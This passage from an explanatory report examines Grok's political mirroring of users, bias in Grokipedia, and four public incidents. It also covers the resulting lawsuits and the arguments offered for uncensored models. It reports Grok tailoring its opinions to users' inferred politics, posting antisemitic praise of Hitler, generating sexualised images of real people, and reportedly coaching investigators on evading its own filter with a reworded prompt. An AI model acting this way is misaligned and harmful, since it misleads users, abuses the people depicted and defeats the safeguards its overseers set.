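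At the end of the abortion conversations, the user asked whether people should have free access to guns, which had not come up before. Grok was the only system whose answer depended on what the user had said about abortion. It gave opponents of abortion more permissive answers about guns, which suggests that it had inferred the user's general ideology and adjusted its answer to match. Grok was able to make that inference. When asked to place the user on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal), it did so in 248 of 250 abortion conversations, and its average ratings were 0.06 for strong conservatives and 9.78 for strong liberals.

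The gun result is the weakest finding about Grok. The effect was about one point between the two ends of the range, and the judges agreed much less about guns than about anything else. The effect was no longer statistically significant when only Claude's scores were used.

Timoneda's last topic was pineapple on pizza, which nobody has a reason to avoid. All six systems shifted towards the user's taste, and Grok shifted the most. Timoneda concludes that the systems are following a policy when they stay quiet about abortion, since the pizza result shows they can agree with people. "Policy" may suggest more planning than the evidence supports. Training can make a model cautious about abortion even if nobody at the company wrote a rule requiring it, and Timoneda accepts that the experiment cannot show what a developer intended.

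### From Grok 3 to Grok 4.3

In February 2026, Timoneda had run the same abortion scripts on an earlier model, Grok 3. It gave almost everyone a non-committal answer until pressed a second time. It then took a position mainly with liberals, including 56% of the strong liberals and 68% of the moderate ones. Its positions leaned toward the user's own side, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. It took a position with strong conservatives only twice, and both times it supported a complete ban.

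By July, Grok 4.3 had stopped following liberals. Its answers to strong liberals averaged 4.7 at the first question, 4.6 after one press and 3.9 after two, so they became more restrictive as the user pushed. It still followed conservatives, with averages of 3.58 for moderates and 0.83 for strong ones, and it answered conservatives more often than Grok 3 had. (The 0.83 differs from the 0.07 in the main experiment because Timoneda used a single judge, GPT-5.5, to compare the releases.)

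With refusals scored at 5, Grok 3 averages 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averages 4.72. The averages differ only slightly, but a liberal user who got an answer from both models would have heard nearly opposite positions. The change fits Musk's stated aims, but an outsider can't tell whether xAI intended it or whether it was a side effect of other training. Nobody can repeat the Grok 3 test, because xAI no longer makes that model available.

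### How much weight the experiment can bear

The main difficulty is that Grok took so few positions. Its abortion pattern rests on 122 scored answers out of more than 700 from users who had revealed their views. Timoneda filled in the missing answers with whichever extreme most weakened the result. GPT-5.5 still mirrored its users on abortion, but Grok's answers could have shifted toward its users' views or away from them. This test is very severe because it adds hundreds of extreme answers that Grok never gave. A milder test assumes only that if Grok would answer a user who presented as a liberal, it would also answer that user as a conservative, or the reverse. Grok's abortion result passes the milder test, but its mirroring on Catalonia does not.

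The AI judges could be biased, because both come from xAI's competitors and were also subjects of the experiment. Timoneda recalculated all the results with each judge alone, and Grok's abortion result barely changed, so favouritism by one judge is unlikely to explain it.

The check against human judgement is less reassuring because it covers only the upper half of the scale, and nearly all of Grok's positions are in the lower half. Timoneda scored 700 answers by hand, and where the judges also gave a score, the two were within a point of each other 78% of the time. But those answers came from an earlier version of GPT that never argued for restricting abortion. The judges may well be just as accurate in the lower half, since a call for a total ban is hard to misread, but nobody has compared them with a person on that kind of answer.

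Grok's 85% also includes every non-committal answer, so it would be wrong to compare it with the refusal rates that sellers of unfiltered models advertise, which may include only explicit refusals.

Timoneda accessed Grok through its API, the connection software developers use, rather than through the account that replies to people on X. xAI gives that account its own system prompt, and a few lines of a prompt can change the answers.

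### What the New York Times measured

In 2025 New York Times reporters studied Grok's public bot on X by varying its system prompt. They asked Grok the same 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. The questions came from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago.

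By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mainly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Decoder reports that the instruction to be "politically incorrect" was one of the changes that shifted answers to the right. Later edits moved Grok back towards neutral, according to Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

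WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes one of these changes. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk complained and promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a longstanding concern of his. Experts have no consensus on the greatest threat to a civilisation, so xAI was choosing which opinion Grok would express.

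The split between economic and social questions shows that the prompt is an imprecise way to steer Grok's answers, since xAI was pushing in one direction and a third of the answers went in the other. According to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, the newspaper thought the result may show how hard it is to give a text generator the politics its owner wants. The method captures only the effect of the prompts, so it would miss any lean that xAI had added or removed by retraining the model.

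The Times found that Grok's answers on abortion had moved left, while Timoneda found that they leaned conservative. Both can be right, because the Times measured change from an earlier starting point, and an answer can move left and still be conservative. The tests also took place a year apart, and between February and July 2026 alone, Grok's answers to liberals about abortion fell by more than four points.

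### Why a fair score and a lean can both be true

In November 2025 Anthropic published a different kind of test, which it ran on its own models and competitors'. As Timoneda describes it, the company gives a model two prompts that ask for opposing positions and compares the responses. One prompt might ask for the best case for stricter gun laws and the other for the best case against them. A model is even-handed by this measure if it argues both sides with equal skill and effort.

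A high score on this test is compatible with everything Timoneda found. A model can write excellent essays for both sides of the abortion debate and then tell a conservative who asks for its own view that abortion should be illegal. Anthropic's test measures how well a model helps people argue, while Timoneda's measures which opinions it gives to which users. Anthropic's paired prompts also come without any earlier conversation, so a model that adjusts its answers to its users has little information about who is asking.

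Anthropic trains Claude to be politically even-handed, according to Vlahos and colleagues. But in Timoneda's experiment, Claude took a position on abortion in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and in 5% or less of its answers to any other group. Those positions were mostly moderate. Anthropic could fairly say that Claude favours neither side of the argument, but liberal users would have reason to complain that it is more forthcoming with strong conservatives.

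Political questionnaires have a similar limitation. Timoneda cites work in which models gave less liberal answers once the user claimed to be conservative. If a model's answers depend on who is asking, a questionnaire from an anonymous researcher records only one set of its possible answers. This probably explains some of the disagreement over whether Grok leans left or right, although the evaluations also tested different versions.

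### What Grok writes when nobody is asking

Grok also writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk calls "Wokepedia". Every reader gets the same article, so any political lean in it can't come from Grok mirroring the user.

Much of Grokipedia's text came from Wikipedia. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly all of Grokipedia's 885,000 articles in its first days and compared them with their Wikipedia counterparts. They measured how similar the passages were in meaning, using much the same method that Kröger and Barkett applied to Grok's answers. A notice credited Wikipedia in 56% of the articles, and those were on average 90% similar to the originals. The others were 77% similar and were concentrated in biography, politics, history and society. Articles on topics that Wikipedia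 lists as controversial had changed more than the rest, so Grok seems to have rewritten articles most heavily on subjects where people disagree.

Grokipedia's sources also differ from Wikipedia's. Wikipedia's volunteers list outlets they consider unreliable and blacklist the worst. About 0.6% of the matching Wikipedia articles cited a blacklisted source, against 5.5% on Grokipedia, which also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times. Triedman and Mantzarlis found more than a thousand citations to conversations with Grok itself. In one, a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. A claim from the reply then appeared in the opening section of his Grokipedia article, with the conversation cited as its source.

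The blacklist reflects the judgement of the same editors Musk accuses of bias, so a supporter of Grokipedia could call the measure circular. To address this, Triedman and Mantzarlis also used independent ratings of websites, and found the same pattern. The paper discloses that Triedman is a part-time contractor for a branch of the foundation behind Wikipedia. Their similarity measure doesn't show which way an article has moved. They offer only examples of this, such as an article on media bias that opens with the "left-liberal slant" of mainstream outlets, and they call their sample far too small to support a conclusion.

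### Does Grokipedia favour one side?

Vlahos and colleagues studied the direction of the lean using 1,394 pairs of articles about people who had served in governments around the world. They measured each politician's ideology by the scores human experts had given the politician's party on nine issues, such as economic policy, immigration and gay rights. They asked four AI models, including Grok 4, to rate every article from "strongly biased against" its subject to "strongly biased in favor".

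The four judges rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles as biased, against 29.7% of the Wikipedia ones. Grokipedia's articles were most flattering to politicians on the economic right and somewhat less favourable to supporters of gay rights than to others, whereas Wikipedia's treated those supporters slightly better. Politicians' ideology explained 22% of the variation in tone on Grokipedia and 6% on Wikipedia. The effects were still modest. A politician one standard deviation further right on economics was rated about a fifth of a point higher on a five-point scale.

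Grok itself rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia. This is the most persuasive detail in the study, since Grok 4 is the judge least likely to be accused of hostility to xAI. Of the four judges, however, Grok rated the two encyclopedias closest together and Claude rated them furthest apart. The judges also differed greatly in strictness, with Claude calling 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%. Vlahos and colleagues based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's, which might have favoured Wikipedia, so they repeated 100 pairs without any definition and got nearly the same ratings. They didn't check the judges against human readers.

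Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, reached a different conclusion about American politicians. They compared 1,614 biographies on Wikipedia and Grokipedia, using a program that estimates, sentence by sentence, whether the author seems to support conservatives or liberals. In their example, both sites report that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed an abortion ban in 2019. Only Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate", and the program rated it almost certain that the author of that sentence supported conservatives.

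In the February 2026 comparison, 89% of the Republican biographies sounded more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, while the Democratic ones hardly moved on average. But Koch and Posztos noticed that individual Democratic biographies had moved in both directions, which the average hides, as it does with Grok's answers on abortion. They matched 1,022 of the politicians to a score based on votes in Congress, which runs from about -1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. On both sites, biographies sounded more conservative as the politician's record became more conservative, and the effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia. The results therefore don't look like plain favouritism towards Republicans, since the biographies of very liberal politicians had moved left.

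An encyclopedia that favoured Republicans would treat all of them better, or push every article in the same direction. One that exaggerated people's existing leanings would make a left-winger's biography sound further left and a right-winger's further right. A Republican reader would have to look up Democrats as well as Republicans to tell the two kinds of bias apart.

Koch and Posztos fitted a line to their data and estimate that Grokipedia moves a politician's biography to the right by 0.067 plus 0.227 times the politician's voting score. The biography of a Republican at 0.5 therefore moves about 0.18 to the right, and that of a Democrat at -0.5 moves about 0.05 to the left. The two terms cancel out at about -0.3, so the biography of a moderate Democrat at -0.1 still moves right. Grokipedia stretches the spectrum from a point on the liberal side of the centre, so conservatives' biographies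 move much further than liberals' do.

The rightward push brings this result closer to that of Vlahos and colleagues, though they measured whether an article flatters its subject, while the other study measured whose side the author seems to be on. An admiring biography of a socialist would count as favourable in the first study and left-wing in the second. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. If it did so everywhere, Vlahos and colleagues should have found flattering articles about socially liberal politicians too, but they found slightly unfavourable ones. The explanation may hold for American members of Congress but not for ministers elsewhere, though nobody has tested that.

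Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the program in the American study can't distinguish an author who takes a side from one who describes a politician's positions in more detail. A longer account of a senator's campaign against abortion could raise the score even if it expressed no approval. They found the same doubling among the articles closest in length to Wikipedia's, so length alone doesn't explain it. They also can't say whether another company's model would write biographies in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from xAI's choices and how much from language models in general.

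They did look for a sign of Musk's own preferences. His political fund, America PAC, spent at least $100,000 in the races of 27 of the Republicans. Those candidates' biographies moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in comparable races without its money. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The comparison rules out a large bonus for Musk's candidates, though not a small one, and spending is only one indication of whom he supports.

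Grokipedia's slant also reaches people who never visit the site. By March 2026, other AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times, according to figures Koch and Posztos cite from the legal publication Lawfare.

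## What has Grok done in public use that xAI had to correct?

Anyone on X can ask Grok a question by tagging its account, and Grok answers in a public post, so strangers can see a bad answer immediately. Between February 2025 and January 2026, xAI had to step in after four episodes: an instruction that shielded Musk and Donald Trump, a series of replies about South Africa, posts praising Hitler, and large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people.

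Three things may have contributed to the four episodes. Grok may refuse too little. xAI may also have given it an instruction that pushed a view, which could make it misbehave even when nobody had asked for anything objectionable. Finally, posting in public can make a bad answer more harmful, because other people see it, share it and copy the request. One way to tell these causes apart is to ask, for each one, whether the episode would still have happened without it.

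### February 2025: sources critical of Musk and Trump

In February 2025, an xAI employee added a line to Grok's prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to PolitiFact reporter Czopek (2025). The employee was targeting the question "Who is the biggest misinformation spreader?", and the change kept Grok from naming Musk. Users discovered the line when they asked Grok to share its "thought process" on the question.

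Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, blamed the change on an "ex-OpenAI employee that hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He wrote that the employee had "thought it would help", that Musk was not involved, and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

The line told Grok to discard evidence against two named people before answering, which made it a filter in a product that xAI sells as unfiltered. More refusals would not have prevented this, because the problem was an instruction that pushed a view. Users found the line before xAI's own staff reported any problem, so public attention helped to correct it.

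Babuschkin's defence is believable, because a company with a settled plan to protect its owner would probably have hidden the instruction better. But he was also conceding that a single employee could change what Grok told everyone about xAI's owner.

### May 2025: South Africa and the Holocaust

Three months later someone changed the prompt again, this time to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. When users asked about baseball, animals or taxes, Grok replied about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that the country's white farmers are the targets of organised killing. There is no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organised such killings, but Musk and Trump were promoting the claim at the time, and Trump had let white South Africans settle in the United States as refugees.

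When one user asked Grok to check a report of a baseball pitcher's pay, it replied about the claim of white genocide in South Africa and did not mention baseball. The reply was less one-sided than the episode's reputation suggests. Grok called the claim "highly debated", which was generous because no evidence supports it. It set out the case made by a farmers' lobby, but also noted that South African courts had called the idea "imagined". Unless the line added to Grok's prompt asked for both sides, whoever wrote it controlled Grok's subject without fully controlling its opinion.

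On 15 May xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". It promised to publish Grok's prompts and to add measures so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". Babuschkin had revealed in February that employees could do this, but xAI promised to prevent it only after it had caused trouble twice.

The instruction caused the replies. Refusals again played no part, because any assistant should answer a harmless question about a pitcher's salary. Because the replies were public, they spread the claim to people reading about sport, but they also exposed the fault, since a private user who got one strange answer might have taken it for a glitch.

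In the same month, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust "without primary evidence", because numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". In the same reply, it called the scale of the tragedy "undeniable". Grok later attributed the answer to a "programming error", according to headlines that Czopek lists. A model's account of its own mistakes is weak evidence, because the model generates it like any other answer and usually has no record of what produced the earlier one.

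The prompt that xAI published that month may explain Grok's false claim about the Holocaust, since it described Grok as "extremely skeptical". The instruction contains no opinion about the Holocaust, but a model instructed to be skeptical, without being told what is well established, may cast doubt on one of the best-documented crimes in history. Nobody outside xAI can show that the line had this effect. If it did, the false claim resulted from an attitude that xAI had instructed Grok to adopt.

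### July 2025: "politically incorrect" claims and praise of Hitler

Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI added instructions to Grok about media bias and "politically incorrect" claims. The aim was to correct what Musk had called a "center-left bias", according to Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*. Musk had also asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke is not real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of deaths. If xAI trained Grok on such replies without checking them, it taught the model falsehoods as fact.

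On 8 July an account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which Czopek describes as a troll, called children who had died after flooding at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok responded that people with surnames like Steinberg "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism", and used a phrase from an antisemitic meme. A user then asked which twentieth-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok named Adolf Hitler. When another user asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

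That evening Grok's account called the posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" and said it was removing them. xAI took Grok offline for a time and, according to the account, began to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". xAI blamed wording in the prompt about not being afraid to offend, but Willison could not find that wording in the published versions.

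Musk blamed too few refusals, while xAI blamed an instruction. Musk's explanation fits the Hitler reply fairly well, because the user's leading question invited Grok to name somebody brutal, and an assistant that resisted such invitations would have declined or answered differently. It fits the remark about surnames less well. The Steinberg account had insulted dead children, which gave Grok a reason to criticise the account's owner but not to generalise about Jews, unless somebody else had prompted it to.

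The posts came within days of the new instructions, which supports xAI's account. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, argued that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such a system responds. "You turn the dial for politically incorrect," he told Czopek, and a flood of such posts will follow. He also pointed out that Grok learned partly from posts on X, many of which contain conspiracy theories. On that view, the instruction could lead to antisemitic posts without mentioning Jews, because encouraging politically incorrect talk was enough to bring out such material from Grok's training.

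xAI's own conduct complicates this. The company kept the "politically incorrect" sentence in Grok 4's prompt, so it evidently didn't consider that sentence sufficient to cause the posts by itself. Grok's remarks about surnames also plainly failed the sentence's demand for good evidence. The likeliest explanation combines the causes: an instruction made offensive claims more acceptable, and a model that was eager to agree carried them as far as its users wanted. By July 2026 something had changed for the better, because Grok 4.3 condemned Nazism throughout Timoneda's experiment.

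More cautious assistants have failed in comparable ways. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people in February 2024 after it drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian. Google had wanted the pictures to show a range of people, so this was another case in which a developer's correction produced an absurd result.

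Publicity mattered more in July than in the two earlier episodes. In a private chat, only the user who asked about historical figures would have seen Grok's repellent answer, but on X thousands could read it, see which sort of question worked, and try it themselves. xAI's immediate remedy addressed this by filtering Grok's answers before they appeared on X, while Grok 4's prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims.

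### The winter of 2025 to 2026: sexualised images of real people

The last and most damaging episode involved sexualised images of real people. In December 2025 xAI opened Grok's tools for generating and editing images to all users, according to a complaint by the state of Virginia described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026). A user could upload a photograph of a real person and, in a few words, ask Grok to show them undressed or in a sexual pose.

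The most widely cited count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against online abuse. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued as Grok AI Allegedly Generated Over 20,000 Sexualised* describes the group's method. Grok's account on X published 4,621,335 posts containing images between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. The researchers checked a random sample of 20,000 and found 101 photorealistic sexualised images that appeared to show children. Scaled up to all the posts, that gives an estimate of 23,338, or one every 41 seconds. Because the estimate rests on only 101 images, sampling error alone could put the true figure between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

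The same method produced an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images, equal to about 65% of the number of posts with images. The researchers could not tell whether the people shown had consented, or whether the original photographs were already sexual, so the total may include pictures that wronged nobody, such as one that an adult requested of herself. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. That figure comes from the middle of the study's estimate, not its lower end, and the study judged only that the images appeared to show children, without establishing that they were illegal. The count could also understate how many sexualised images Grok made, since it covers 11 days and leaves out images that users created in Grok's app or on its website without posting them to X.

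### What xAI limited in January 2026, and what got past the limits

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January, and other countries opened or widened investigations. xAI responded by restricting image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argues that the restriction "simply made that generation profitable". The restriction has some merit, since a payment record helps the police identify an offender, but Grok would still make the images for subscribers.

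In mid-January xAI went further and announced that it had blocked users from generating pictures of people in revealing clothing wherever this was illegal, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. The restriction fits xAI's promise at launch to empower users "subject to the law", and it meant that a woman's protection depended on which country's law applied to the user.

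Virginia alleges that this limit left a large gap, because people could still make such images through the separate app and website. In February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users stated explicitly that the people in them had not consented. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation in June found explicit deepfakes (realistic fakes) of famous women still on Grok's platform. Removing old material was also slow. Of the 101 images of apparent children in the January sample, 29 were still publicly accessible in posts on 15 January, and some others remained available at separate web addresses after the posts were gone.

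The main cause was that Grok refused too little. With so few refusals, it is hard to see what else could have stopped a user who asked for a picture of a stranger undressed. xAI's refusal policy at the time depended on clear criminal intent, and a user who uploads a photograph and asks for a smaller swimsuit has not shown any. The Reuters test is harder for xAI to explain, because those users had made it clear that the people pictured did not consent, and Grok complied anyway.

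Grok's instructions made refusal even less likely. Virginia's complaint quotes published prompts that told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that a person is under age. Both lines are defensible on their own, since most people who ask for a picture mean no harm and adults do call one another girls. But in a tool that could undress people in photographs, they told Grok to settle doubtful cases in favour of the person asking rather than the person at risk. Unlike the February 2025 instruction, which promoted a view about Musk, these encouraged permissiveness.

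Public posting added to the harm of these fake nudes, because Grok's account published them on a social network, where the subjects' colleagues and families could find them and other users could copy the requests. Vergnolle argues that X's risk assessments should have covered this combination of an image generator and a huge platform. European law requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. None of the three annual reports X had produced assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

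### Whose fault the images were

xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), blames users. It calls sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and says that nonconsensual explicit images of real people have no place in Grok either. It says that it acts against abusers' accounts, notifies law enforcement and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". It has brought at least three federal lawsuits against users. X's safety team said that people who made this material with Grok Imagine, the image tool, did so by "deliberately violating our Terms of Service".

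The defence has some merit. People who use a tool to make abusive images are responsible for them, and every image company has users who try to get around its limits. Some users openly traded "jailbreak" prompts, although Virginia complains that Musk's companies were slow to close the gaps those prompts exposed.

The defence is less convincing on how hard users had to work. Virginia's investigators opened a test account and found that Grok sometimes blocked a request but carried out much the same one when it was reworded. When they asked why it had blocked one, Grok identified the words that had triggered the filter, suggested ways to avoid moderation and drafted a new prompt, which it then carried out at their request. According to the complaint, Grok also did not ask whether a photograph showed a real person or whether that person had agreed. No court has yet tested these allegations.

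Jones goes further, claiming that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", which xAI used to attract users to a lagging product. He points to the company's original promise to answer "spicy questions". Answering such questions is very different from generating fake nudes, but the marketing makes it harder for xAI to present Grok's permissiveness as an accident.

### The lawsuits and investigations

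The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, both Democrats, coordinated separate state lawsuits against SpaceX, X and the AI subsidiaries, filed on 23 November 2026. Each state relies on its consumer protection law, so the cases concern what the companies told the public as well as what users did. Libnanews' *Grok* notes that SpaceX had already disclosed, in its financial reporting, an October notice from Virginia about the safeguards announced for Grok.

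Virginia accuses the company both of advertising loose limits and of misleading people into thinking the limits were tight. These accusations are consistent because they concern different periods. The company advertised loose limits first, with the launch text and "Spicy Mode". The statements Virginia calls false are the ones X made in January 2026 about new restrictions. Virginia would have had a harder time alleging deception if the company had never claimed to have fixed the problem.

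Virginia wants the companies to give up any gains from the practices and to pay $2,500 for each wilful violation it proves. The total would depend on how a court counts violations. Both states also want court orders to stop the practices. Neither case has been decided.

Individuals are suing too. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing Bloomberg's coverage, reports that several plaintiffs allege Grok made naked images from photographs taken of them as children. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, claims that users made sexualised images of her. SpaceXSI denies liability in her case and argues that obviously fictitious AI-generated material cannot breach a person's right to privacy. This doesn't strictly contradict its public statements, because a company can condemn an image and still deny that it breaks a particular law. If accepted,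 however, the argument would leave people like Asato without a privacy claim over images that were easy to recognise as fake.

The European Commission has been investigating since January 2026 whether X properly assessed and limited the risks of putting Grok on its platform. It had not reached a decision by early December, when a separate European ban on AI tools for making nude images of people took effect. Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry in February 2026 into how Grok on X processes Europeans' personal data, including children's. The US Federal Trade Commission is examining how several companies, including SpaceX, judge the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers.

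### What SpaceX told its investors

SpaceX gave its frankest account of these dangers in its May 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, a document in which American companies must list what could go wrong. Grok's "Spicy" image mode lets users make sexual images and videos, and its "Unhinged" voice mode gives the chatbot a combative personality. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the filing, which describes both as features designed for "more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs".

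SpaceX also listed "heightened risks", including explicit content, misinformation, images made without consent and material that could be considered harassing or discriminatory, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). It warned that the modes might also prompt action by regulators, anger users or advertisers, and limit where it could sell its products. Lawyers make such lists as long as possible because a company that warned investors is harder to sue when something goes wrong, so the warnings are not an admission that SpaceX considers the modes a mistake.

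SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the revised version of 1 June, disclosed investigations in the United States and abroad, as well as proposed class actions, over allegations that people had used the company's AI to create explicit images without consent and sexualised images of children. The company also told investors that it had lost access to certain markets because of regulators, presumably a reference to bans such as those in Malaysia and Indonesia, and that Apple or Google could remove its apps from their stores if it broke their content rules. It warned that features with "less constrained outputs may increase the risk of regulatory scrutiny", which comes close to conceding a drawback of the whole sales pitch.

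SpaceX had a litigation reserve of $530 million in December 2025, but *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* explains that only part of it related to complaints about Grok's sexualised images. The whole reserve was a little under 3% of the company's 2025 revenue of $18.6 billion. SpaceX's first quarterly report, published on 4 August 2026, put the reserve at $354 million. MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026) quotes the company as calling these losses "probable and reasonably estimable". A reserve shrinks when a company pays a claim as well as when it decides a claim is less of a risk, so the fall does not by itself show that the legal risk from Grok has eased.

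Neither sum measures the cost of Grok's failures. Swift (2026) reports in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* that the legal costs in the August report also come from privacy litigation in California, disputes over content moderation in Europe and the United States, and patent cases in Texas and elsewhere. The reserve covers only losses that the company considers probable and can estimate, so it may not include a serious claim with an uncertain outcome. Virginia and Oregon sued more than three months after SpaceX published the August figure.

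## Who else makes unfiltered models, and what reasons do they give?

SpaceX warns its investors about Grok because it runs Grok itself and is responsible for what happens on its machines. Most other makers of unfiltered models are small companies or lone programmers who post their models for anyone to download, and they can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. They remove refusals by retraining a model or editing it directly. Their reasons vary more than their methods, and affect what they add to a model as well as what they remove.

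### Hartford's case for owner control

Hartford noticed that many free models refused the same things ChatGPT did. Their makers had trained them on example conversations written by ChatGPT, so its limits passed to them, he writes, "like a big brother teaching little brother". He thought those limits reflected American popular culture, American law and progressive politics. Someone in another country who downloaded a free model therefore got values that neither they nor its maker had deliberately chosen.

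This is the background to his argument that culture varies between countries and between factions within them, so every group should have a model that suits it. Taken alone, this argument supports having many models with different limits. For example, a model built for a conservative church might well refuse more than ChatGPT does.

Hartford justifies a model with no limits with what he calls "composable alignment". He thinks each group should add its own rules, and that this requires a model that follows instructions but has no rules of its own. He told 404 Media, in *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*, that he does not oppose alignment but thinks it belongs "in the hands of the service providers". His examples were Catholic community services, Planned Parenthood, Disney and the fast-food chain Chick-fil-A. A Catholic charity could tell its assistant not to help anyone arrange an abortion,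 and Planned Parenthood could use the same Dolphin model for an assistant that books abortion appointments.

The argument for Dolphin is strongest for groups that want fewer limits than existing models have, because a system prompt may not undo refusals learned in training. Groups that want more limits need Dolphin less, since they can add them to a cautious model. In either case the service provider sets the rules, so a child talking to Disney's assistant gets the rules Disney chose.

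His first example of a legitimate use is fiction. A mainstream model may refuse to help a novelist write scenes of rape, torture and murder, although *Game of Thrones* is full of them. He also defends plain curiosity, since wanting to know how a bomb works is very different from building one. Others give more official reasons. In the NPR report carried by WYSU, Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, mentions catching criminals and computer security research, and Samuel Hunter, who studies counterterrorism, says police might simulate possible attacks.

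These uses require different behavior from a model. A developer could help the novelist by training a model to distinguish a murder scene from a murder plan, while still having it refuse to explain how to make bombs. The police and the curious reader want the dangerous information itself, and they may phrase the request exactly as a bomber would.

Hartford argues that people are responsible for how they use the information a model gives them, as they are for how they use a car or a knife. He also argues that because a computer belongs to its owner, a model running on it should answer whatever the owner asks.

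Hartford does not extend that argument to popular chatbots that anyone can reach on the web. He calls it "unarguably a good thing" for them to resist controversial and dangerous questions, and adds that doing so protects the company politically and legally. On this view, ChatGPT may reasonably refuse to explain how to make methamphetamine, but the owner of a downloaded model should decide whether it answers.

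Hartford also asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to rebut his essay, and published the result as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. Its first objection was the risk of misuse. Hartford commented that both sides had some validity, "But my argument is stronger and, of course, correct." Because he had told the model to explain why the author was wrong, the exchange doesn't show which side it would have favoured if he had asked neutrally.

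The developer of a program that automates the removal of refusals gave NPR a more political reason. He objects that a "very small set of entities", meaning the big AI companies, decides what is acceptable. He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". Hartford's ownership argument would hold even if there were many AI companies and they made good decisions, because it concerns what people may do with their own property. The developer's reasons depend on there being few such companies, and on governments and large firms having unrestricted models that they deny to everyone else.

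### Venice's commercial reasons

Venice turned this idea into a product. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a study of who makes and spreads such models, 10a Labs (2026) says Venice commissioned its model from Dolphin's creator. Dolphin's makers call it a collaboration. They made it by altering an existing Mistral model, and OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025) gives its release date as 9 July 2025. According to a description copied by FriendliAI, it became the default for all Venice users.

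A default model on a website is much like the services for which Hartford had accepted limits. He could reply that Venice is much less popular than ChatGPT, and that people who use a service advertising an uncensored model know what they are getting. But the ownership argument no longer applies in its original form, since the customer doesn't own the machines the model runs on.

Dolphin's makers offer businesses a different argument. They complain that companies such as OpenAI control the system prompt and the model versions, and sometimes change them without notice, which can break software that depends on them. A shop that has tested its customer-service assistant for months might find one morning that it answers differently. This is a real problem, and a downloadable model solves it because the shop can keep the same file for as long as it likes. But Mistral's original model, with its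 refusals intact, solves it equally well, so the complaint is a reason to use open weights but not to remove refusals.

Venice also markets itself on privacy, which appeals to people who want to ask about an illness or write erotica without a large company keeping a record. Privacy is separate from refusing little. Someone who runs Dolphin at home can disconnect the computer from the internet, while a Venice customer has to trust Venice to keep their conversations private.

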